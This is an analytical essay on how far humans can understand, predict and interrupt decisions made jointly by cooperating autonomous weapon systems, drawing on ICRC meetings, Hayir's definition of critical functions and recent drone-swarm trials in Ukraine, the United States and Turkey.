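# Human understanding and control of decisions made jointly by autonomous weapon systems

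## Cooperating weapons, critical functions and the claim to be judged

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Several weapon systems can also work as a group, exchanging data by radio while their software determines which unit searches, which strikes and when. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Cooperation makes the question of human control harder because the behaviour that matters may belong to the group as a whole and not appear in any single unit's instructions. A group's "decision" here means that its software has picked one course of action out of several, and does not imply that the drones deliberate.

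In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal published a Ukrainian officer's account of a typical drone operation against a Russian trench, which Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces. An operator gives three drones, one for reconnaissance and two with small bombs, a zone in which to look for an enemy position and the command to engage once they spot it. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then work out which of the two will release its bombs over the target, and when. The officer's unit had used the drones' software, made by the Ukrainian company Swarmer, more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Others had flown as many as eight, and the company had tested 25. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) reports from the same newspaper story that the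 drones can also set the order of attack and adapt when a battery runs low.

The operator chose the zone and gave the order. The drones divided the roles among themselves and settled the timing, but they did not draw up a list of targets. *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* (Straight Arrow News) reports Swarmer's assurance that people approve the strikes. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) describes much the same arrangement. Software helps to find the drone with the best position, payload and chance of survival, while the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves, so they have an interest in the matter. Their account is compatible with the officer's only if "final decision" means an approval given some time before the bombs fall. Neither account gives the length of that interval,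 which may be the most important number for a lawyer.

Other groups of drones divide the work differently. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration by the company Auterion on a Maryland farm. The operator picked out five patches of pixels on a camera image of a tank, one for each of five quadcopters, and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank one after another with chalk charges. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a cargo-carrying system in which software computes routes for the whole group and prevents collisions, and the operator takes manual control for the final minutes. All of these are cooperating drones, so a legal reviewer can learn very little from the word "swarm" in a brochure.

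Suppose stretcher-bearers reach the trench after the operator has given the order. The operator would want to have known beforehand roughly how long the group takes to attack and how far from the trench a bomb might land. If one bomber is still circling, it would help the operator to know whether that bomber has a weak battery, a broken link or a different aim point. The operator would also need a command that reaches both bombers before either releases its load.

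### How the ICRC came to speak of critical functions

When the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together 21 states and 13 independent experts in March 2014, there was no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system. For that meeting, the ICRC (2014) used the term to mean weapons that can independently select and attack targets, with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking them. Armed forces already had such weapons, mostly for defence against rockets and missiles. The ICRC thought that studying them closely might show how much autonomy people would find acceptable.

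A second meeting followed in March 2016 at Versoix in Switzerland, with 20 states and 14 experts. The working definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) is any weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. "Select" covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets; "attack" covers using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying them. The ICRC based the definition on the human's role rather than the machine's sophistication because it thought that simple and sophisticated weapons raise the same questions: whether the weapon can select and attack targets lawfully, whether a person or state can be held responsible if something goes wrong, and whether the weapon is ethically acceptable at all. The ICRC added that it was not proposing a prohibition, and that the definition includes existing weapons that do not necessarily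 raise legal problems.

Some participants at Versoix thought this too broad to serve as a basis for regulation, since it included weapons that states regard as lawful. One speaker agreed that selecting and attacking were important but argued that the human role in other parts of the targeting process would also affect whether a weapon was legally acceptable. If so, the list of critical functions may be too short, and cooperation between weapons is an obvious candidate to add.

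### The legal rules behind the word "critical"

The relevant law is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, and most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require commanders to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. Article 36 requires a weapons review, in which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC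 reported in 2014 that nobody doubted that this law governs autonomous weapons, but that no standard methods existed for testing autonomous systems, which leaves reviewers without a settled way to carry out the required review.

At the trench, the harm a commander must expect depends partly on which bomber releases its load and when. The group decides both, so cooperation can affect the legal assessment even where a person has chosen the target.

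### Hayir's test and the five groups of functions

Nurbanu Hayir (2022), in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, accepts the ICRC's approach but finds its wording vague about which functions are critical and why. Hayir notes that treaties on particular weapons define each weapon by the features that make its use likely to breach international humanitarian law. The protocol on blinding lasers, for instance, singles out lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Hayir argues that a definition of autonomous weapon systems should work the same way, so a function is critical if autonomy in it makes breaches of that law substantially likely.

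Hayir assesses that likelihood by looking at the interaction between the weapon and its target. Autonomous attack affects it greatly, while autonomous refuelling hardly does. The article doesn't set a threshold for "substantially" or explain how to measure it, so in practice the test is how close a function is to the moment when weapon and target meet.

The functions Hayir sorts come from *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Boulanin and Verbruggen collected data on 381 military systems with some autonomous function, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were of unclear status. They grouped the functions into five categories, and one system can have functions in several categories.

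| Group of functions | What it covers | Systems counted by Boulanin and Verbruggen | Hayir's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Navigation, take-off and landing, homing on a target, following a soldier or vehicle | 277 | Not critical |
| Targeting | Identifying, tracking, prioritising and selecting targets, and in some systems attacking them | At least 154 | Critical |
| Intelligence | Detecting explosives, intruders, gunfire or objects of interest; making maps; assessing threats | At least 56 | Critical where it forms an integral part of engaging a target |
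| Interoperability | Sharing data and coordinating with other systems or with people | 55 | Premature to call critical, but may become so |
| Health management | Recharging or refuelling, finding faults | 42 | Not critical |

The dataset, which was not meant to be complete, concentrates on large arms-producing countries and leaves out guided munitions, so its counts give only a rough idea of which functions were common in 2017.

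Hayir may dismiss mobility too quickly in arguing that, if a breach occurred, autonomy in navigation would not be the reason. A speaker at the ICRC's Versoix meeting had described a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack and complete freedom in how it gets there, and pointed out that it could do civilian damage by driving through a village. The fault there would lie in navigation, well before weapon and target meet. The example does not refute Hayir's test, which concerns the likelihood of breaches and could give a different result for that robot. But it suggests that a function's distance from the target is a poor guide to how likely it is to cause a breach. This also applies to cooperation, much of which happens before the attack.

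### Why cooperation might be critical

Interoperability functions let a system work with other systems or with people. Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish plain information sharing between machines, where each system pursues its own goals, from collaborative autonomy, where several systems coordinate their actions to pursue a common goal. They found four kinds of collaborative operation in research and development: moving in formation, surveillance over a large area, guarding or blocking an area, and "distributed attacks", in which weapon systems would divide targets among themselves. They illustrate distributed attacks with a British project in which one drone would identify a target and hand it over to a smaller drone.

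According to Hayir, the importance of cooperation normally depends on the function it serves. A distributed attack is critical because it is an attack. By the same reasoning, flying in formation is not critical, because it is a form of mobility. If this were always true, a reviewer who had properly examined the targeting functions would already have covered everything that matters, and a separate entry for cooperation would add nothing.

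However, Hayir suggests that two techniques might make interoperability functions critical. Randomised algorithms make some choices by chance, so the same input can produce different behaviour. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. With these techniques, systems that cooperate towards a common goal may reach decisions that people cannot understand or, worse, cannot interrupt. Such decisions would affect the meeting of weapon and target, so the functions behind them would be critical in their own right. Hayir concludes that it is premature to call interoperability functions critical, but that future versions may be.

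Hayir writes of the "increasing use" of randomised algorithms. But in the SIPRI study, which Hayir relies on elsewhere in the article for information about these algorithms, Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that they are rare in safety-critical systems, including weapons, because they make behaviour less predictable. Practice may have changed between 2017 and 2022, but Hayir cites no source showing that it did. Hayir also paraphrases a randomised algorithm as an instruction to do "anything to attain" a goal once the system sees a certain thing. That is closer to a description of goal-directed planning, in which a program can search for the best way to a goal without leaving anything to chance. Random behaviour also doesn't require a plan, as when a robot vacuum cleaner turns left or right at random.

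The worry about machine learning has better support. Boulanin and Verbruggen compared systems that run on deep neural networks to black boxes, because people can observe their inputs and outputs but hardly the process between them. They also reported that the use of machine learning in weapons had not gone beyond experimental research. Neither they nor Hayir point to a group of weapons that coordinates by a learned policy (a rule, produced by machine learning, for choosing actions), so in 2022 this part of the argument was a forecast.

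The word "premature" rests on the premise that collaborative autonomy is mostly in the research phase, which no longer holds. Hayir took this view from the SIPRI study, and in 2017 every system that Boulanin and Verbruggen found capable of operating in a swarm was still in development or demonstration. Ukrainian units now use coordinating drones in combat. Fink and Westlake report more than 100,000 combat missions supported by Swarmer's software since April 2024, though they do not say in how many of these the drones divided the work among themselves, and Straight Arrow News described the operations in 2025 as small in scale. Scale may matter less than Hayir supposed. Hayir doubts that the Turkish attack drone STM-Kargu cooperates autonomously, partly because a swarm of 30 is small and 30 minutes in the air is short, but the attack on the trench needed only three drones.

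Hayir also states the condition for the claim inconsistently. In the main argument, the condition is that people cannot understand or interrupt the joint decision. At the end of the article, interoperability functions will be critical to the extent that the technology "affects the involvement of humans in the cooperation", which is a much weaker condition. An operator who supervises three drones instead of flying one is already involved in a different way, so the Ukrainian drones might meet the weaker condition today. The stricter condition is the one worth testing, because losing the ability to understand or interrupt a joint decision would matter to a commander.

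Hayir elsewhere treats the possibility of human intervention as irrelevant to whether a weapon system is autonomous, and relevant instead to how people use the weapon and whether that use is lawful. Yet Hayir also gives the inability to intervene as a reason for calling cooperation critical. The two positions are probably compatible, since whether a function runs on its own is a different question from whether its doing so endangers the law. But Hayir does not explain this, and a negotiator who used the argument for a treaty text would have to.

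### Predictability, understanding and intervention

Hayir's fear about joint decisions concerns both understanding and intervention, and earlier the article presents both randomised algorithms and machine learning as threats to predictability. Understanding, intervening and predicting are different abilities, and people can lose one and keep the others.

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what the group will do, either unit by unit or in total. If the software at the trench tossed a coin to pick the bomber, people could predict that one of the drones would release its bombs inside the zone the operator had set, but not which one. The British definition of an autonomous system that Boulanin and Verbruggen quote allows for this situation: the overall activity of an unmanned aircraft will be predictable though individual actions may not be. Whether this is predictable enough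 depends on whether the two bombers are interchangeable. If one carries a much larger bomb, the coin toss also determines how much harm to expect.

Understanding is how well people can explain why the group did, or is doing, what it does. In the coin example, they understand it perfectly. The reverse could happen with a learned policy, which might send the same bomber first in every trial without any engineer being able to explain why. The engineers could then predict the group's behaviour from its record, as long as conditions stayed close to those of the trials. If conditions changed, poor understanding would lead to poor predictability, because nobody would have much basis for saying what the group would do next.

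Intervention is a human action after launch that changes or stops what the group is doing in time to affect the outcome. Neither chance nor machine learning prevents this by itself. Hayir connects them to a loss of intervention only by remarking that machines' solutions to problems may sometimes exclude humans, which is weak support. Speed and communications are the main limits. An operator with a reliable radio link can halt a slow group without understanding at all how it makes decisions, but may be unable to stop a fast group that follows simple rules. Fink and Westlake concede that once links begin to fail in contested airspace, there may be little opportunity to correct poor intelligence.

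The same difficulty came up at Versoix over a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off at any time. A speaker who was asked whether the system's speed left time for a person to intervene replied that it operated only for limited periods. That restriction is sensible but does not answer the question, because even in a short period the system can fire before anyone has time to stop it.

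Complying with the law requires all of these abilities, at different moments. Predictability matters before launch. One speaker at the same ICRC meeting argued that a commander who does not know when, how and where a machine will attack cannot carry out the legal duties that go with the attack. The duty to call off an attack requires the ability to intervene. Reviewers need to understand the system to judge whether good behaviour in a trial will carry over to a battlefield, and investigators need to understand it after a strike has gone wrong. The ICRC (2019) insists on human control for both legal and ethical reasons, and control in that sense requires more than a stop button.

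### The order of the assessment

A reviewer, commander or negotiator assessing a cooperating group should first find out what the group decides for itself, because a cargo convoy and a distributed attack call for very different scrutiny. They should then examine the causes Hayir names, namely how random choice combined with the interaction of many units affects predictability, and how machine learning affects understanding. Engineers can partly study these effects on paper, but only tests of the whole group will show how it behaves, since a unit that performs well alone may not do so with others. A group can pass such tests and still confuse its operator, so the operator's understanding needs to be measured separately. The next question is whether people can limit the group before launch and stop it afterwards, because an operator may understand what is going wrong but lack the time or the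 radio link to prevent it. With those answers, one can decide Hayir's question of whether the functions that let weapons cooperate should count as critical, or whether a proper examination of targeting already covers them.

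## Finding out which decisions the group makes for itself

A coordinated attack involves at least six decisions: detecting an object, identifying it as a target, assigning a unit to it, choosing when to attack, replacing a unit that drops out, and calling off the attack if it should not go ahead. An assessor can begin by listing these decisions and finding out who or what makes each one. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) describes a design method of this kind, called function allocation, in which designers identify every step of the targeting cycle and assign it to a human or a machine. With a finished weapon, the assessor has to discover an allocation that somebody else made, possibly without writing it down.

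Parts of the list are easy to complete for the three Ukrainian drones at the trench. The operator chose the zone, the reconnaissance drone looked for the enemy position, and the drones decided which bomber would attack and when. It is harder to establish who identified the target. Swarmer's assurance that people approve the strikes could mean that somebody looked at a camera image of this trench and agreed to bomb it, or that somebody agreed in advance to the bombing of whatever position the drones found in the zone. A person gave approval in either case, but in the second case that person did not identify the target.

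Labeling each decision "human" or "machine" also hides how much the human left open. Suppose an operator sends six identical drones against three objects and orders two drones to each. Software can assign the drones in 90 ways, but because they are identical, each object receives the same attack every time, apart from differences in timing and direction. If the operator doesn't require two drones per object, there are 729 possible assignments. More importantly, the number of drones sent to each object can now vary, with 28 possible distributions, including sending all six to one object. The machine assigns the targets in both cases, so the inventory should also record the limits on its choices.

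Some of the people who shape a decision are far from the attack. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes an experiment in which soldiers supplied the images used to train software to recognise objects on a battlefield. If that software later identifies a vehicle, the soldiers' choice of images has influenced the identification, and an assessor may need to know what they left out.

### Shared data and joint decisions

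Data sharing and collaborative autonomy can look the same from outside because both involve radio messages between units. A practical test is whether a unit's action depends on what another unit has seen or on what another unit is going to do. If one drone sends a truck's coordinates to a second drone, whose operator then decides whether to attack, the drones have shared data. But if the second drone leaves the truck alone because the first is already on its way, they have made a joint decision.

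Data sharing still belongs in the inventory, because an error by one unit can reach all the others. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warn that a malfunction in one drone could affect the behaviour of other drones or even the whole group. *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* (2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), points out a further problem when drones come from different countries, which is that different algorithms may interpret the same information differently. If one ally's software classifies a vehicle as a rocket launcher and another's classifies it as a lorry, there has to be a rule about which classification prevails. Whoever wrote that rule has made part of the decision to attack, even if the engineers describe the link as only data exchange.

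### Four places where a decision can be made

Verbruggen sorts cooperating groups into four structures. Under centralised control, a leader commands every unit. Under hierarchical coordination, commands pass down through several layers. Under coordination by consensus, the units decide together, for instance by voting or holding an auction. Under emergent coordination, each unit responds only to the units around it, and these responses produce the group's behaviour. Verbruggen includes centrally controlled groups because policy discussions do, although many roboticists would not call them swarms.

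The group's structure determines where an assessor has to look for a decision and what evidence of it will remain. Verbruggen suggests that a weapon could log every decision it makes for operators to assess afterwards, but how much operators would learn from the log depends on the structure.

Six drones, numbered 1 to 6, carry one charge each. They have found a rocket launcher, a radar and a truck. An operator has approved all three as targets and ranked them in that order of importance. Drones 1 and 2 are heading for the launcher, 3 and 4 for the radar, and 5 and 6 for the truck. The enemy then shoots down drone 2, leaving the launcher one drone short.

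**Centralised control.** A single planning program, on the ground or aboard one of the drones, tracks every drone's position. It looks for a replacement, finds that the truck ranks lowest, and orders drone 5 to the launcher. Because the program makes the decision in one place, a log kept there can contain everything that went into it: the reported positions, the ranking, the order and the time. An investigator could rerun the program on the same data to see whether it gives the same order. Verbruggen notes that the behaviour of centralised groups is easier to plan in advance, but that such groups are sensitive to the loss of their leader. If the planner was aboard drone 2, which the enemy destroyed, its log is lost too, unless the planner had been sending copies elsewhere.

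**Hierarchical coordination.** The drones now fly in pairs, led by drones 1, 3 and 5, and a controller above them assigns each pair to an object. Drone 1 reports the loss of its partner. The controller orders the pair assigned to the truck to give up a drone, and drone 5, which leads that pair, sends drone 6. This replacement took two decisions. The controller's log can show only why the truck lost a drone, and drone 5's log can show only why it was drone 6. If a rule let drone 1 carry on alone without asking, the controller's log would contain no decision about a replacement, and someone who examined only that log might conclude that nothing had happened.

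**Coordination by consensus.** There is no leader, so the remaining drones hold an auction for the empty place. Each announces how many seconds it would need to reach the launcher. Drone 5 needs 20 seconds, drone 3 needs 30, and the rest need longer, so drone 5 goes. But suppose jamming blocks drone 5's message, and the rules require the other drones to confirm a winner. Drone 3 then wins, which leaves the radar one drone short. Because the radar has a higher priority than the truck, a second auction moves a drone from the truck to the radar. The launcher and the radar end up with two drones each and the truck with one, as before, but the attack comes later and different drones carry it out. Without the confirmation rule, drones 3 and 5 might both have flown to the launcher.

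An investigator could not explain this outcome from any single drone's log. They would have to collect the logs of the five surviving drones, align their timestamps, and notice that drone 5 sent a message that no other drone received. Verbruggen reports that people cannot readily perceive the local interactions in a consensus-based group while they are happening, so the events would be no easier to follow at the time. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that such a group may need several rounds to find the best solution, so the logs may contain several provisional decisions before the final one.

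**Emergent coordination.** The drones exchange no offers and do not have the operator's ranking. Each follows the rule "fly to the nearest object that has fewer than two drones around it". When drone 2 disappears, drones 5 and 6 are still on their way to the truck but are closer to the launcher than to the truck, so both turn towards the launcher. When one arrives, the launcher has two drones again, so the other turns back to the truck. If they arrive together, the launcher gets three drones and the truck gets none.

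The logs would contain positions, sensor readings and changes of course, but no entry recording that one drone had replaced another, so an investigator would have to infer it. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that emergent coordination can work without any direct communication between units, so there may be no messages to examine either. In this example, the drones also stopped following the operator's ranking, and nobody noticed. The launcher received a replacement because it was nearby, and would not have received one if the truck had been nearer. Such behaviour is hard to predict because nobody programmed it into any single unit.

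Real groups can mix these structures. A leader might assign the targets while the drones settle the timing by auction, so an assessor should record the structure separately for each decision. News accounts of the attack on the trench don't give enough detail to do this. They report that the drones "work out" which of them will bomb, which would be true whether the reconnaissance drone gave the orders or the two bombers compared offers.

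### What armed forces had by 2017, and what they have now

The 55 cooperating systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen counted in 2017 included some that worked with soldiers or piloted aircraft as well as with other machines. In those already deployed, machines cooperated with each other only by exchanging or relaying sensor data and target information. Developers had demonstrated more extensive cooperation. In 2016, American combat aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones for a surveillance test, and 13 US Navy boats worked together to identify, surround and harass a vessel under one person's supervision. Human operators supervised every such project that the study found, but there was generally very little detail about what they did.

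In 2019, Verbruggen still expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away. About six years later, a Ukrainian unit reported that it was regularly using drones that divided an attack among themselves, though with three drones rather than a hundred.

Sources disagree about how common this has become in Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary on a Ukrainian military news site, says Swarmer's system has elements of real swarm behaviour. It says that, besides dividing up roles, the drones can react to losses, adjust their routes and coordinate parts of the attack without a separate human command for every decision. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) describes current technology as one operator controlling several platforms, and finds that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

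These assessments conflict less than they seem to. Militarnyi agrees that combat use is still on a small, tactical scale, and RUSI is looking for groups with collective intelligence that react to new situations on their own. Neither gives a reason to doubt the officer's account of the trench. However, that account is much weaker evidence than the number of articles about it suggests. The Cipher Brief and the other reports take their figures from the same Wall Street Journal story, so an assessor should count them as one source.

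A weapon can be highly autonomous without cooperating with other weapons, so reports of autonomous strikes are not in themselves evidence of joint decisions. According to InternetUA, Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, puts the number of autonomous strikes in Ukraine by drones with its technology at 6,000, but those drones acted singly. Their strikes may raise serious questions about how a weapon selects its target, but they don't show that weapons made decisions together. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target with the help of a map drawn by people, which is not evidence of joint decisions either.

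### Auterion's five drones and the Pentagon's trials

In Auterion's demonstration on the Maryland farm, the operator made most of the important decisions, although the five quadcopters appeared to attack jointly, rising in a V formation and striking the tank in turn. The operator recognised the tank on the lead drone's camera, chose the aim points and started the attack. Each drone then tracked its own patch of pixels and would have followed the tank if it had moved.

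That leaves little for the drones to have decided among themselves. They may have communicated to match each drone to a patch and space out the impacts, or they may have followed a fixed list and a fixed delay. An engineer could quickly say which, but until one does, the demonstration is good evidence of autonomous flight and tracking and weak evidence of collaborative autonomy. Auterion has gone further in other tests. In one, shown in a video the Pentagon published in January 2026, its drones used live explosives to destroy three inflatable tanks in a coordinated attack at a National Guard base in Florida. The company has also controlled two groups of 11 drones at the same time.

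The Florida strike was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition to develop autonomous groups of drones. In the competition's trials, the drones do more of the targeting than they did on the farm. An official told Bloomberg that the drones may detect and attack a target autonomously, but that a human commander confirms the choice. In a trial in June 2026, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area of operations. Human commanders rejected the proposals.

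An inventory makes it easier to see what went wrong and what worked. The drones detected the targets and misidentified them. They also proposed targets in a place where they were not supposed to attack. That error should have been much easier to avoid, since checking whether a vehicle is inside a boundary does not require recognising it. The commanders kept the decision to approve a target and made it correctly. This is evidence that human approval can catch a mistake, though it comes from a trial, and commanders under fire may look less carefully. The official did not name the companies involved, so the episode should not be held against Auterion, which the official said did well in that round.

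The official called the human role "over the loop", somewhere between in the loop and out of it. The label doesn't help much in working out whether a person decides to attack. A person does if nothing can attack until a commander has looked at the particular target and agreed, but not if the drones can attack while the commander is still looking.

### Other trials in Europe, Turkey and the United States

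In August 2026, The Times reported on trials by at least six European defence companies in which one person could control 18 drones at once. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Карпенко, 2026), a summary on the Russian state news site Vesti, adds that American contractors have demonstrated autonomous networks of more than 100 drones and that the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" with up to 500. These figures show how many drones one person can keep in the air, which matters for the operator's workload, but they don't show who chose the targets. The ratio would be the same if one person launched 18 drones along 18 routes planned the day before.

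The French company Thales began flight trials of its SwarmMaster system in 2026. Its aim, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*, is to let drones work together under the control of a single operator. "Control" here could mean anything from approving each strike to pressing a start button. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reports coordinated drone strikes in a live-fire demonstration in November 2026. "Coordinated" is also ambiguous, since the drones could have divided up targets in flight or soldiers could have scheduled the strikes.

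A reassurance about one system can easily seem to cover others used alongside it. At Fort Bragg in August 2026, the US Army tried out drone swarms, robotic trucks, mine detectors and a turret for shooting down drones. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that the turret fired only with human authorisation, and takes this to underscore that people remained part of critical decisions. This is true of the turret, but it doesn't show which decisions people made for the swarms.

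Some developers are more specific. The Israeli company Elbit sells Legion-X, a system that connects aerial and ground vehicles. Kayser and Pletsch report that an operator uses a tablet to assign tasks and send the group to investigate an area, and must approve any attack on a potential target the group detects. They add that the approval requirement could be removed in future. Elbit advertises the management system as "battle-tested", but an assessor has no publicly known cases of its use to examine.

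According to BoltFlight, the Turkish company Havelsan has demonstrated attack quadcopters that took their target data from other unmanned systems. Damaged drones left the mission without operator input, and the rest continued the coordinated attack. This is the manufacturer's claim, but it is useful because few manufacturers mention the decision to withdraw a damaged drone. Withdrawal will often be a safety feature, but if the remaining drones take over the damaged drone's target, it also changes which drone attacks which target, and the operator may find out only afterwards.

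### Kargu-2 and its two separate controversies

The Kargu-2, a small multi-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, became famous in 2021 when a United Nations panel of experts on Libya mentioned it in a report. Hayir says the panel cited it as the first lethal autonomous weapon system to launch a fully autonomous attack. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the panel claimed that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". This is a narrower claim, since a weapon programmed to attack in this way may never have done so. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that the Kargu-2 attacks autonomously and said that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order. That procedure is evidence of how those forces intend to use the weapon, but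 it does not establish what the software would do if somebody used it differently.

The dispute over Libya is about the connection between an operator and a munition. It has no bearing on whether Kargus cooperate, which depends on the connections between munitions. A single Kargu could attack without a link to its operator, and 30 Kargus could divide up their work while a person approved every strike.

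Most of the evidence for cooperation comes from STM, whose *Swarm Technologies* describes a decentralised design, chosen so that losing one unit cannot disable the group. As the drones scan an area, they detect possible targets, share them with the whole group and present them to the user. The group can fly in formation and split into smaller groups to deal with several targets, either by fixed methods or by AI. According to a Turkish newspaper article cited by Kayser and Pletsch, if one Kargu is attacked or malfunctions, others take over its task.

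STM's other descriptions are harder to reconcile. Kayser and Pletsch report that communications in STM's swarm project can be centralised or distributed, and elsewhere STM advertises mixed groups of vehicles "under a unified command-and-control (C2) architecture". These statements need not contradict the claim of a decentralised design, because the radio network, the chain of command and the software that allocates tasks are separate, and a group could be centralised in one and decentralised in another. But somebody who read only the word "decentralised" could wrongly conclude that no person or central program directs the drones.

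The Kargu's cooperation is better described as unproven than unlikely. Hayir's doubts about it rest partly on the size of the swarm and its short flight time, but reallocating a task after a loss takes only two drones and a few seconds. If the group works as advertised, it has collaborative autonomy at least in dividing up its tasks. Kayser and Pletsch describe a 2019 video from STM that shows Kargus flying in formation and a simulated attack, which is weak evidence of how they would perform in a real one.

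The table below applies the inventory to these groups, using descriptions from their makers, users or reporters. "Open" marks a decision that an assessor would still have to ask about.

| Group | Detect | Identify | Assign | Time the attack | Replace a lost unit | Call off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, at the trench | Reconnaissance drone | People approve, at an unclear point | Drones choose the bomber | Drones | Drones | Open |
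| Auterion, Maryland | Operator, through the lead drone's camera | Operator | Operator picks the aim points; matching of drones to them open | Operator starts it; spacing open | Open | Open |
| Swarm Forge, June 2026 | Drones | Drones propose, commanders confirm or reject | Open | Open | Open | Commanders can reject a proposal; later stages open |
| Legion-X | Group of vehicles | Operator approves the attack | Operator assigns tasks | Open | Open | Open |
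| Havelsan | Other unmanned systems and sensors | Open | Open | Open | Damaged drones leave and the rest continue | Open for the group |
| Kargu, as advertised | Drones | Drones propose targets to the user | Software can split the group | Open | Other drones | Open |

The last column has the fewest entries. Manufacturers have little reason to advertise how an attack fails to take place, but this information and the time left to act may matter most to a commander.

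### How the word "swarm" misleads

Publicity uses the word "swarm" for groups that make hardly any joint decisions. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters take off in formation and send video to operators on the ground. Keeping formation requires coordination, but Boulanin and Verbruggen considered it the simplest and most mature kind in 2017, because each unit only has to keep a set distance from the others. In 2026, the Turkish company Baykar showed five K2 drones flying in complex formations, later joined by ten smaller Sivrisinek attack drones. TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster, reports in the same passage that the software allows the swarm to detect and strike targets autonomously. A reader can easily conclude that the formation flight demonstrated autonomous strikes.

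Kayser and Pletsch conclude that most swarms at public shows and military demonstrations are not true swarms, because a person controls them remotely or they follow a preprogrammed formation and route. Militarnyi makes the same objection to reports of Russian "swarms" of Shahed attack drones. Hundreds may arrive together, mixed with decoys to overload the air defences, but they generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. Verbruggen calls such an attack, with many weapons but no coordination between them, a proto-swarm.

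Even careful writers disagree about whether to call some attacks swarms. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones hidden deep inside Russia to attack bases for strategic bombers. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like" and notes that the drones used autopilot software and machine vision. Militarnyi argues, in effect, that the intelligence came from the human planners, who spent 18 months choosing the targets and getting the drones into position, and that the drones did not act as a collective. The inventory of decisions makes the label unimportant. People chose the targets and the timing, software helped individual drones to fly, and nobody has shown that the drones made any decision together.

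Drones may also make decisions as a group without being called a swarm. "Single operator, multi-platform" suggests a person flying several drones, and "coordinated autonomy", the phrase Fink and Westlake prefer, suggests good management. Three drones are hardly a swarm in the ordinary sense. An assessor who examined only products sold as swarms would spend a long time on ten Swedish quadcopters with cameras, and might never look at the three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves which one would drop its bombs.

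## Judging what random choice and local interaction do to predictability

After identifying which decisions a group makes for itself, an assessor needs to find out how well people can foresee them. Hayir gives randomised algorithms, which leave some choices to chance, as one reason people might not foresee these decisions. The random draw is usually a small part of the procedure, and a programmer still decides which options it covers, how likely each one is and what happens after the draw.

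### Why designers leave some choices to chance

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe how a random choice between two predetermined alternatives can free a machine that keeps repeating an action that will never achieve its goal. Groups of identical units have a similar problem. Suppose two drones with the same software arrive at a gap between buildings that is wide enough for only one. As long as nothing distinguishes them, any fixed rule makes both do the same thing. If the rule is to wait whenever another drone is there, both wait forever, and if the rule is to go, they collide.

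To break the deadlock, each drone announces "go" or "wait" at random, and they repeat this until their announcements differ. Each round has a 1 in 2 chance of success, so they need two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten is 1 in 1,024. Numbering the drones and letting the lower number go first would also break the deadlock, without randomness, so an assessor might ask why the designer didn't do that.

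The coin toss never sends both drones into the gap, but nobody can predict how long it will take. Computer scientists call this a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning that its answer is always right but its running time varies. A Monte Carlo algorithm finishes within a set time but has a known probability of giving a wrong answer. If the programmer programs the drones to fly on after ten rounds even if the toss is undecided, it becomes a Monte Carlo algorithm, with a 1 in 1,024 chance that the drones fly on without settling who goes first. Batteries run down and targets move, so software in a weapon will usually need a deadline like this. It matters a great deal whether the drones give up at the deadline or attack with whatever answer they have.

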